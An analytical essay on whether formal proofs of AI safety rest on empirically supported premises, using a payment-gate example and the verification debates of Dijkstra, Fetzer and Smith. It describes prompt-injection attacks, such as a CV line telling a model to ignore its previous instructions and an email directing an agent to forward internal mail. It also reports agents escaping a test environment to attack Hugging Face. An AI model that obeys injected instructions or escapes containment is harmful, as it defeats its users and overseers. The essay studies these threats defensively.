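# Whether guaranteed assurance for AI systems ultimately rests on empirically validated assumptions

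## What a guarantee states and what it takes for granted

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a written description of what it must or must not do. Engineers have applied it to compilers and the cores of operating systems, and some AI safety researchers want to extend it to AI systems, which developers now vouch for mostly by testing. A successful proof yields a guarantee that, if certain premises hold, the system never violates a stated property. The guarantee depends on these premises, but the proof does not establish them.

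The value of a guarantee depends on those premises, and people disagree about how much. If only testing and experience support the premises, a proved system may just be a well-tested system with more documentation. Alternatively, the proof may remove a kind of doubt that testing cannot. The disagreement matters in practice because AI models now act as agents that read mail, browse the web, run code and spend money for their users.

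### Two ways to vouch for an agent

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in text an AI system reads as data, to get the system to follow them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a more damaging case, in which a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox and one email contains hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the agent forwards them, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

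Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, and programmers know how to fix it. They mark which parts of a query are data, and the database engine then never runs those parts as commands. David C argues that developers can't separate data from commands this way in a language model, because it only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far, whoever wrote it. On this account, prompt injection may never go away entirely, and developers should use ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what the model can do.

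To show that an agent is safe to use, developers usually measure its attack success rate, the share of testers' attack attempts that succeed. One of the tests Anthropic uses is a benchmark of 37 scenarios that the security firm Gray Swan built from attacks used in public competitions. The harms it covers include data theft and unintended financial transactions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of zero percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but on the Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0 percent of the time.

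That zero was measured on 129 scenarios. What it implies about the next scenario depends on where that scenario comes from, and an attacker can choose it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and replayed them word for word against browser agents. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. A program then revised each failed injection, using the agent's response as feedback, until it worked or the attempts ran out. Against the same agents, the average success rate rose to 78.79 percent, and the highest was 95.41 percent. An attacker like this, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works, is called an adaptive attacker. The result does not show how Opus 5 would fare against one, but it does show that a success rate depends on the attacks as well as the agent.

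The other way to vouch for a system is to prove a theorem that holds for every input, including the ones nobody has thought of. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, that testing and simulation provide no formal guarantees, while formal verification can cover even the worst case. They add that worst-case guarantees are hard to get, partly because the tools do not scale to large systems and partly because proofs require assumptions about the environment.

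A theorem also needs a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, distinguishes validation, which checks whether the developer built the right system, from verification, which checks whether the developer built the system right. A proof belongs to verification. The paper describes formal verification as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and the dispute is about those assumptions.

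Proofs about software are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them, so verification engineers use a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects a written proof. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small trusted core called the kernel does the final checking. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### A gate for payments

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent reads email, so anyone who has its address can try to inject instructions. The company cannot prove much about the language model. Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. The company therefore leaves the model unchanged and puts a small conventional program, called a gate, between the agent and the bank.

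The company's owner holds a private key, which is a long secret number. To approve a payee, the owner uses the key to sign the payee's account number. This produces a digital signature, a string of digits that anyone can check. Cryptographers believe that only the holder of the key can produce it. The account numbers and their signatures go on a payee list. When the agent requests a payment, the gate looks up the account on the list and checks its signature. If the check passes, the gate releases the money and records the payment in a log. If the account is missing or the check fails, the gate refuses the payment and leaves the log unchanged.

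The property to prove is that the gate never releases a payment to an account the owner has not signed. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, provide a convenient notation for statements of this kind. Let $G$ be the gate program, let $x$ be everything that reaches it from outside (the agent's requests, in any order, and whatever anyone writes into the payee list), and let $s$ be a number of steps. $\mathrm{Viol}(G,x,s)$ is true when, after $s$ steps on input $x$, the log contains a payment to an unsigned account. The specification is then

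$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(G,x,s),$$

or in words: for every input and every number of steps, there is no violation.

Testing checks the values of $x$ one at a time. With ten-digit account numbers, there are ten billion possible payees for a single request and $10^{20}$ possible pairs for two requests in a row, which is too many to test them all. The proof instead uses an invariant, which is a property of the gate's state that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. Here the invariant is that every payment in the log went to an account the owner had signed.

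At the start the log is empty, so the invariant holds trivially.

After that, only four kinds of step matter. The gate may refuse a request, or someone may write a new entry into the payee list, and neither changes the log. The owner may sign another account, which adds to the set of signed accounts, so payments that were in order before are still in order. Finally, the gate may release a payment, but only when the signature check has passed. Since only the owner can produce a signature that passes, the owner must have signed that account, so the new line in the log is in order, and the old ones still are.

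A violation would be a payment in the log to an unsigned account, which the invariant excludes. The invariant holds after zero steps, and whenever it holds after $s$ steps, it holds after $s+1$. By induction, it holds after any number of steps, on any input. Kang and Kim point out that each part of such an argument concerns a single state or a single step, so a prover can prove each part from the code without tracing any run.

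The language model appears nowhere in the proof. An attacker may fool it completely, every day, and the theorem still holds.

### Six premises

But the company wants to know whether its money is safe, and the proof can establish that only together with six premises.

1. The specification matches what the owner meant. The property mentions accounts. It does not mention amounts, dates or reasons, so an injected email that gets the agent to pay a listed supplier forty times over violates nothing.
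2. Every payment passes through the gate. If the agent can also find a company card number in the mailbox, money can leave while the log stays spotless. Kang and Kim give a real case of an overlooked route: in July 2026, agents running on an OpenAI research model left an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.
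3. The proof checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only proofs that follow the rules of its logic.
4. That logic is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive both a statement and its negation in it. In an inconsistent logic one can prove anything at all, including the safety of a broken gate.
5. The compiler and the hardware are faithful. The proof is about the gate's source code. A compiler translates that code into machine instructions and a processor carries them out, and either can depart from what the programmer wrote.
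6. Nobody can forge the signatures on the payee list. The proof used this at the step where the gate releases a payment. It requires the owner to keep the key secret, and it also requires a hardness assumption: an unproved belief that a computation, in this case working out a valid signature without the key, cannot be done within a stated amount of time.

Much of this list depends on what engineers call the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For the gate, this includes the compiler, the operating system, the processor and memory, and the proof checker. The reason for building a gate is to keep the language model out of the trusted computing base.

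The list need not have six items. Kang and Kim sort the premises of a safety proof under four headings, and a hardware engineer could split the fifth item into a dozen. A different design would also need a different list. For example, a gate with its payees fixed in the code would not need signatures, though the owner would have to change the program to add a supplier.

### The conditional statement and its conclusion

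Let $A$ stand for the six premises and $C$ for the conclusion that no money ever goes to a payee the owner has not approved. The proof supports the statement "if $A$, then $C$", but the company wants $C$ on its own. Inferring $C$ is trivial once someone asserts $A$, but asserting $A$ requires evidence about the actual gate and the server it runs on.

Asking whether a guarantee is certain can mean asking whether the conditional statement is certain, or whether its conclusion is certain to hold for the deployed system. Much of the disagreement over formal verification comes from people answering different questions.

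The conditional for the gate is about as certain as anything gets, since a reader can check the cases in a few minutes. Proofs about real software are far too long for that, so confidence in them depends on the checker and its logic. Premises 3 and 4 therefore bear on the conditional itself. If the checker is unsound, the gate may still be good, but the company has lost its reason for thinking so. The other four premises do not affect the conditional. If someone forges a signature, the statement "if nobody can forge signatures, the money is safe" is still true, but its assumption is false, and the money is lost despite the valid proof. Kang and Kim make the same point about the July escape. If someone had proved the test environment safe using a model in which the registry only fetched packages, the proof would have been correct and the agents would still have got out.

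A claim is empirically validated when its support comes from observation, testing, track record or failed attempts at refutation, and not from proof. The premises about the gate have this kind of support. People read the specification and try odd cases against it. They list the routes by which money can leave and look for ones they missed. They trust the compiler because it has worked before. For some premises, a proof could replace part of this support. An engineer can verify a compiler, for example, but the proof would rest on new premises about whatever the compiler runs on.

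Premises 4 and 6 are less straightforward. Whether a fast method of forging signatures exists is a purely mathematical question, but cryptographers believe that none exists largely because capable people have looked for one and failed. The support for consistency is similar. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and a proof in a stronger theory only raises the same question about that theory. The remaining support, as Kang and Kim note, is that logicians have studied the question for a century. "Empirically validated" thus describes how a claim is supported, not its subject matter. Anyone who reserves "empirical" for claims about physical things will find fewer empirical premises on the list, and may reach a different answer on whether guarantees rest on them.

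A measured rate also depends on premises. The 129 scenarios suggest that few future attacks will succeed if those attacks resemble the ones in the test. Alur and colleagues warn that statistical methods rely on assumptions about the distribution of inputs that may not hold in practice, and an adaptive attacker tries to violate those assumptions. Theorems and test results therefore both have premises, and there are roughly three views on how they differ. The first is that a proof differs in kind from a test record because it covers every input, which no list of passed tests does. The second is that any claim about a running system is empirical, because mathematics can settle facts about a program as an abstract object but never about the machine that runs it. The third is that a proof moves the uncertainty from the behaviour of the whole system to premises that people can check more easily.

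## The view that a proof differs in kind from a test record

Programmers argued about this long before there were attacks on AI agents. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1969) considers a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that sampling a black box's answers can never show convincingly that it is correct, and that a convincing demonstration has to use the box's internal structure. A famous corollary is that program testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

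### One exploit against every input

Kang and Kim restate that remark in logic. For the payment gate $G$, anyone can check whether $\mathrm{Viol}(G,x,s)$ holds for a particular input $x$ and number of steps $s$ by running the gate and reading the log. An exploit is a pair $x, s$ for which it holds, and a single exploit proves that the gate is unsafe. The claim that an exploit exists is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, meaning that one such pair, called a witness, is enough to prove it. Safety is the opposite claim, that no pair produces a violation, and claims of this form are $\Pi_1$ statements. A tester who has tried a million requests has settled those million cases but not whether the next request will produce a violation.

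A cleverer search does not close the gap, even if an AI model trained on every known exploit tries the most promising attacks first. Kang and Kim prove this in a result they call Proposer Independence. In their set-up, a proposer offers candidate attacks in some order, a checker runs each one, and a stopping rule ends the search after a number of tries that may depend on the program. The search reports "unsafe" at the first success and "no violation found" if every candidate fails. A report of "unsafe" is always right, because the search has found an exploit, but "no violation found" is wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the proposer is and however many tries the stopping rule allows.

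The proof is short. Suppose the search missed only finitely many unsafe programs. Someone could put those programs in a table, look there first, and run the search on everything else. That procedure would sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe, and it would also solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, which is to tell of any given program whether it ever halts. To find out whether a program halts, one would place it in front of a program known to be unsafe. The combination is unsafe exactly when the first program halts and lets the second one run. (This assumes that running the first program neither causes a violation nor prevents the later one.)

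The result shows that no general rule for when a defender may stop looking and call a program safe can work for all programs. One can still prove a particular program safe, as with the gate. The result also doesn't measure how often a good search misses an exploit, and the programs where it does may be ones that nobody would write.

### Assurance without degrees

Kang and Kim define assurance so that a proof differs in kind from a test record. A statement is assured in a formal system when someone has a derivation of it in that system. The system must be consistent, and a program must be able to check its proofs. It must also be fixed in advance, because otherwise people could add whatever they wanted to prove as an axiom. Assurance in this sense has no degrees, since either someone has a derivation or nobody does, so passing more tests brings a program no closer to it.

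The idea comes from a companion paper, *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (Kim and Kang, 2026), on when a machine has learned a true probability, such as the chance that one word follows another. Kim and Kang require that the machine's estimates converge on the true value and that the machine can derive that they will. Kang and Kim call a machine that converges without such a derivation a lucky guesser. They put a program that has only passed its tests in much the same position, since it may be perfectly safe but its users have no assurance about the next input.

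Kim and Kang are just as strict about statistics. Statistical bounds commonly assume that each observation comes independently from one fixed source. No finite record implies this, so a statistician has to add it as an axiom. Kim and Kang argue that the reasoning is then circular when the target is a true probability, because the assumption presupposes the structure that the probability describes. By this standard, a measured failure rate doesn't provide even weak assurance.

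That does not adequately separate proofs from tests, because a statistical bound is also a theorem given its sampling assumption, and this conditional statement is as certain as the one about the gate. The gate's proof avoids the charge only because Kang and Kim keep the claim that the model matches the real server outside the derivation. A statistician could do the same with the sampling assumption. The two theorems still differ in their conclusions, since if all the premises hold, the statistical theorem limits how often the system fails, while the proof rules out failure on any input.

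### The one attack in a hundred

Security engineers care about that difference because they expect someone to look for the failures. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, argued that a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks is inadequate, since motivated attackers keep trying until they find the one percent that gets through. If each attempt had an independent one percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. With 500 attempts, the probability is over 99 percent, and attackers who learn from their failures need fewer attempts.

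Published defences have done badly against adaptive attackers. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, Willison described *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally been published with reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, and participants in a 500-person competition defeated them all.

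Newer models hold up much better. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, an archive of the same blog, Willison describes a public challenge from 2026 in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. Willison accepted that training had made such attacks much harder, but wrote that 6,000 failures did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a commissioned test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode that automatically screens the agent's actions. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded.

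Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack on the same mode worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and then running code that loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison first presented this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker's website.

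The episode counts against test records because the harm came by a route that the 720 attempts had not covered. But a proof that the agent never follows injected instructions would not have covered that route either. The 99 percent argument also relies on attackers being able to try again with little expense or risk. When each attempt costs money or risks exposure, a low success rate protects people better than Willison's grade suggests.

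### Proof as the only route to control

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect eventually to surpass the best humans at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and design. They reason that an AI could not do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it became. In their plan, powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. An AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be very small. The checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python.

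Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that only proof is enough starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms, meaning every mathematical structure in which the axioms hold, can be proved from those axioms. They add that computers have only finitely many states, and infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it. They reject evidence of safety as a substitute for proof because an adversary can manufacture evidence.

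The argument depends on the machine having finitely many states. With infinitely many, a property could hold on every actual run and still lack a proof, because the axioms also have nonstandard models in which a violation occurs after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number. With finitely many states, one could in principle check every state the machine can reach, and the finished check would be a proof. So a safe finite machine always has a proof of its safety, though the proof may be too long for anyone to write down. The argument gives people a reason to look for proofs, but a machine for which nobody has found one may still be safe.

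Finiteness also raises an objection to Kang and Kim. If real machines have finitely many states, neither Turing's theorem nor Proposer Independence strictly applies to them. Testing every case would then amount to a proof, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out for functions with a finite set of inputs. A proof and a test record would differ in the number of cases covered, not in kind.

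Kang and Kim concede that the theorem does not strictly apply. They reply that a machine with $n$ bits of memory can have $2^n$ states, which no defender can check. A single kilobyte allows about $10^{2466}$. A complete list of checked states would be a proof, because the defender would know that nothing was missing, but in practice the list is never complete. This is a good reply, but it means that for real machines the argument rests on Dijkstra's point about the multiplier instead of on undecidability. His point is that a proof covers every case, which a feasible set of tests does not.

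Tegmark and Omohundro also need proofs about physical devices. They expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and it has. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many of them with Lean formalisations. Proofs about physical devices are harder, and the problems Tegmark and Omohundro list for future work include bounding the error in treating a physical system as a computation and proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack on it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier concern from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that the relevance of a safety proof based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

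### Four places where risk remains

Kang and Kim make a weaker claim about proof. They argue that once someone has proved a program safe, the risk moves to the proof checker, the consistency of the theory, the definitions, and the match between the model and the deployed system.

The proof checker is a program, so the claim that it accepts only valid proofs is also a claim about every input, and accepting a single invalid proof would refute it. AI-assisted testing found such faults in Lean's kernel in 2026. Kang and Kim suggest checking proofs again with an independent checker, proving the kernel correct in another theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect.

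The definitions include the specification, which only human readers can compare with what the owner meant.

To match the model to the deployed system, someone has to decide which of the server's channels count as inputs and which events count as violations. These decisions are definitions inside the formal system, so only a comparison with the actual server, not a derivation, can show that one is wrong. Kang and Kim place the July breach of Hugging Face at this matching step.

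Mathematicians also depend on proof checkers, consistent theories and good definitions, but they treat these as shared background and don't re-examine them for each theorem. Unlike mathematicians proving a theorem about prime numbers, security engineers also have to worry about whether their proof matches a deployed system, and adversaries test that match. The payment gate also depends on the assumption that its signatures are computationally hard to forge.

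### Why people believe the theory is consistent

A safety proof needs a consistent theory. If the theory includes basic arithmetic, consistency ensures that it never proves an unsafe program safe. Suppose a theory with basic arithmetic proves an unsafe gate safe. Because the gate is unsafe, some input $x_0$ produces a violation after $s_0$ steps. That run is a finite computation, so the theory can prove its outcome by tracing it. The theory therefore proves both that a violation exists and that none does, which makes it inconsistent.

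Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) warns against reading too much into this. Any consistency proof has to assume something, and a sceptic could question that assumption even if Gödel had never proved the theorem. The theorem also doesn't imply that only a stronger system can prove arithmetic consistent. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent from a different assumption, a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers to an infinite ordinal called $\varepsilon_0$.

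Artemov (2019), in *The Provability of Consistency*, disputes the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. The theorem concerns a single formula that expresses consistency, whereas Artemov expresses consistency as a scheme and offers a proof of it that can be carried out in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Even if the proof succeeds, it gives someone who doubts PA little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent PA would prove the same thing.

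*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) gives a reason for believing that PA is consistent that does not depend on a track record. Anyone who accepts that the whole numbers are a definite realm, in which every arithmetical statement is either true or false, can see PA's axioms as true. Whatever follows from true axioms is also true, and truths do not contradict one another. Extending this reasoning to stronger theories requires accepting arbitrary infinite sequences, and then arbitrary functions, as equally definite. Lean's theory is far stronger than PA, so people who trust it on these grounds are accepting much more than the definiteness of the whole numbers.

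The other reason is experience. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from axioms, wrote that mathematics would survive the discovery of a contradiction, but could not claim that this opinion rested on "anything more than experience". *Bourbaki, Theory of Sets, Chapter I, Description of Formal Mathematics* (Aitken, 2022) quotes the passage and recalls a supporting case, in which Ernst Zermelo and others modified naive set theory without compromising the rest of mathematics. The belief that mathematics would survive a contradiction is weaker than the belief that there is none, but it is almost as useful for the gate, because the proof needs little beyond induction over steps and engineers could redo it in the repaired theory.

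This is a problem for the definition of assurance. A century without a contradiction is finite evidence for a claim about every possible derivation, and Kang and Kim hold that such evidence assures nothing. But they also require the formal system to be consistent before anything counts as assured in it, so assurance depends on a premise that may itself not be assured. They acknowledge this, and respond that consistency is a single, long-studied statement shared by every proof in the theory, while the safety of each new program is a new statement supported only by its own tests. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on one unproved statement being better supported than another, which is a difference of degree.

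### The claim about the running machine

Dijkstra never thought that a proof settled what a physical computer would do. He wrote that people who prove a program correct for an ideal machine should not be amazed when an imperfect machine runs it incorrectly, and advised them to state which properties of the machine the proof relies on. A proof about a division program, for example, relied only on exact whole-number arithmetic within a fixed range.

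Dijkstra also admitted to a blunder of this kind. While implementing the programming language ALGOL 60, his team chose to treat two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last stored digit. As a result, $a$ could equal $b$ and $b$ could equal $c$ without $a$ equalling $c$. A proof that inferred $a = c$ from the other two equalities would have been valid, but programmers could not have relied on its conclusions about that machine. The team quickly reversed the decision.

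So the difference in kind holds for the program as a mathematical object, but confidence in the company's actual server comes in degrees, as the support for the premises does. The proof still has an advantage there. If all six premises hold, it rules out a violation on every request, while a tester who has not covered every case cannot rule one out on the next request.

An attacker who wants the gate to pay an unsigned account therefore gains nothing by writing cleverer emails, and has to show that a premise is false instead, for example by finding a second route to the money. Kang and Kim note that if engineers can list every route, they can check all of them, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the deployed system. If they can't, "no other route exists" is again a claim about every case, and the routes they have already checked do not prove it.

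## The view that a claim about a running system is always empirical

Kang and Kim treat the match between a proof and the deployed system as one of four places where risk remains. Other writers think it is the whole question. The company built its gate to keep money in a bank account, and money leaves that account through a physical machine that no theorem fully describes. On this view, the claim the company cares about was always empirical, and a proof is at most one piece of evidence for it.

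Some arguments for this view show only that a guarantee is fallible. Others aim to show that a guarantee is no better than a good test record. Pointing out that a guarantee's premises might be false is not enough to show this, because tests also rest on premises that might be false.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone explains the proof to colleagues, then circulates a draft. Referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it in their own terms and eventually use the theorem in other work. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues concluded that confidence in a theorem comes mostly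 from this scrutiny and little from the proof by itself.

Proofs about programs get no such scrutiny. They are long and shallow, even a small program can need dozens of pages, and nobody explains one informally to a friend. De Millo and colleagues also considered automated verification, imagining a programmer who feeds in 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this message would never appear for a real program. Even if it did, they argued, the programmer would have to take it on faith and still would not know how the program behaves outside its intended limits.

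That prediction failed, since engineers have verified compilers and the cores of operating systems. In 2010 DeMillo and Lipton defended a narrower version in *Too Much Debate?*, a page of letters in Communications of the ACM. They wrote that there were still no human-written proofs of real systems, and that nobody had a formal specification of Windows 7.

Proof checkers address the first of these points. If one small program checks every proof, people can scrutinize that program instead of reading each proof. Many people use it, some try to break it, and others write rival checkers. So the social process still matters, and trust in a checked proof rests partly on the checker's track record rather than the gate's.

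Two other points in the 1979 paper have lasted better. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to a formal specification must be informal, and no proof covers it. Agreement between a program and its specification is weaker evidence when people have adjusted each to fit the other, as they usually do when a first attempt fails.

The paper also describes a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. If the company dropped its daily payment limit because someone had proved the gate correct, a false premise would cost it more than before. The proof would then leave the company worse off than a test record might have, although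 the fault would lie with the decision to drop the limit.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. He credited it with excellent observations but thought it framed the debate badly by contrasting sensible engineering that ignored verification with an unrealistic idea of verification that only naive proponents held.

### Correct relative to a model

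On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, and the United States did not counter-attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented the alarm.

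Smith's explanation is that designers always write a program for a model of the world, which keeps some details and drops others. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal and often miss bicycles. Designers write the specification in terms of the same model, so a proof of correctness shows only that two descriptions agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The running system, however, acts on the world, including everything the model leaves out. The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of a formal specification too.

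A valid proof that a program meets its specification doesn't guarantee that the program does what the programmer intended. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers, $A$ and $B$, whose product is a given number $C$. Someone writes a program, gives a valid proof that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The programmer changes the specification to exclude 1, and the next version, which also has a valid proof, returns −1 and −14.

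Smith's argument shows that guarantees are fallible, but it also applies to many tests. A simulation also relies on a model, so passing it does not show whether the model fits the world. A benchmark of staged attacks has the same weakness, because its designers decided in advance what attackers do. Smith put more trust in a system's track record in the setting where it will be used, and considered a proof "at best added insurance, not a replacement, for real life experience".

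People learn well from experience when the same events keep recurring. A radar crew can learn about moonrise quickly because it happens often, but an attacker who has found a second route to the company's money may use it only once.

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer went further and argued that program verification was impossible in principle. *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures.

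1. Proof gives conclusive knowledge only of abstract things.
2. A program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and what it does depends on physical causes.
3. People can learn how a physical system behaves only through experience, which never makes a prediction certain.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

For the payment gate, this means that the invariant holds for the program as a mathematical object, but the running server's behaviour depends on its memory chips and power supply. In a later letter to Communications of the ACM, Fetzer compared a program proof to a check of a house's blueprints, which cannot guarantee that the builders followed them.

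Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. Any program, including one running on real hardware, meets a specification that is true whatever happens, and the proof takes a single step. But Fetzer could simply limit the claim to specifications that some physical event could violate.

The argument succeeds with that limit and if "guarantee" means certainty. It shows that the company can never be certain that no money will go to an unapproved payee, but it does not affect the conditional statement about the gate.

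### The replies to Fetzer

Ten researchers responded in *Editorial Process Verification* (Communications of the ACM, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man, arguing that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Dijkstra and Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had held the view his critics called a straw man.

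Neither Hoare nor Dijkstra seems to have thought that proofs could rule out a broken chip, though the evidence is mixed. Hoare wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be found "by means of purely deductive reasoning". But the sentence included the words "in any given environment", and in another passage, which Rapaport quotes in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, Hoare described confidence as limited by "the reliability of the electronics". Dijkstra also warned about imperfect machines in 1969.

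The logician Jon Barwise replied more constructively in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), pointing out that all applied mathematics has the gap Fetzer described. People state axioms that seem true of the world, or build a mathematical model of it, and then prove theorems. The theorems are informative about the world only if the axioms are true or the model fits, and mathematics usually cannot prove that. In a letter to Barwise, the mathematician Richard Dudley gave the example of a satellite, whose orbit people can predict very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be.

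Barwise thought program proofs were in a better position than most applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand them reasonably well. Three of Fetzer's other critics, whom Barwise quotes, argued that the gap between model and machine is very small at the level of circuits, where a physical gate nearly always behaves like the logical function it implements.

But Barwise was much less confident about modelling a computer's surroundings. A proof that the whole system does its job needs a model of the people who use it, including what they believe about the program and what they want from it. Barwise wrote that, compared with this, modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake". The comparison with applied mathematics therefore supports some premises better than others. The company has good reason to trust its model of the processor, but less reason to trust its model of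 all the ways an agent with a mailbox might get money out of the bank.

Fetzer's argument gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a 1990 newsgroup post, Fetzer accepted that proofs provide inconclusive evidence about a program's performance and have a place among other methods, but insisted that nobody can know whether a life-critical system works unless it has been tested. Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, answered that testing provides no absolute guarantee either. Johnson is right, because the third premise applies equally to a machine that has passed a million tests. Fetzer later conceded that a system's past state may be a misleading guide to its future state.

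The same discussion produced an example of what tests can do that proofs cannot. Johnson had heard that a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, killed patients by emitting too much power. Johnson proposed a remedy much like the payment gate, sending every request for power through one routine that refuses anything above a fixed limit, so that nobody need worry about what the operator types. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accident, replied that the machine had released the correct radiation, but the filter that should have reduced the dose reaching the patient was not in place.

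A proof about Johnson's routine could have been valid, and the power could have stayed within its limit, and patients could still have died. An instrument placed where the patient lies would have detected the missing filter even if nobody had thought to model it, but only under the settings somebody tried. One reason to use both methods is that a proof covers inputs no tester reaches but leaves out parts of the world that a test on the real machine includes. Paulson (2025) is similarly practical in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, arguing that people who verify a system must address every assumption somehow, but not necessarily with another proof.

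### Reliability without proof

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Hoare conceded that proof had played only a small direct part in making large programs reliable, though the theory behind it had improved how programmers thought. The paper credits the programs' reliability to methods that other engineers also use: strict design reviews, well-aimed tests, correcting errors in products already on sale, and deliberate over-engineering.

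This evidence about results counts strongly against the idea that only proof can make software dependable, but it is less reassuring about attackers. Fixing the failures customers run into makes further failures rarer because customers tend to make similar requests, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for requests nobody has made before.

### The objection applied to AI

Proposals for provably safe AI have revived the argument, often with much weaker models than the ones Barwise had in mind. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds discusses a plan that combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI safe relative to both. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to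 show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the effort would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

One of the talk's examples is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesisers should have to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

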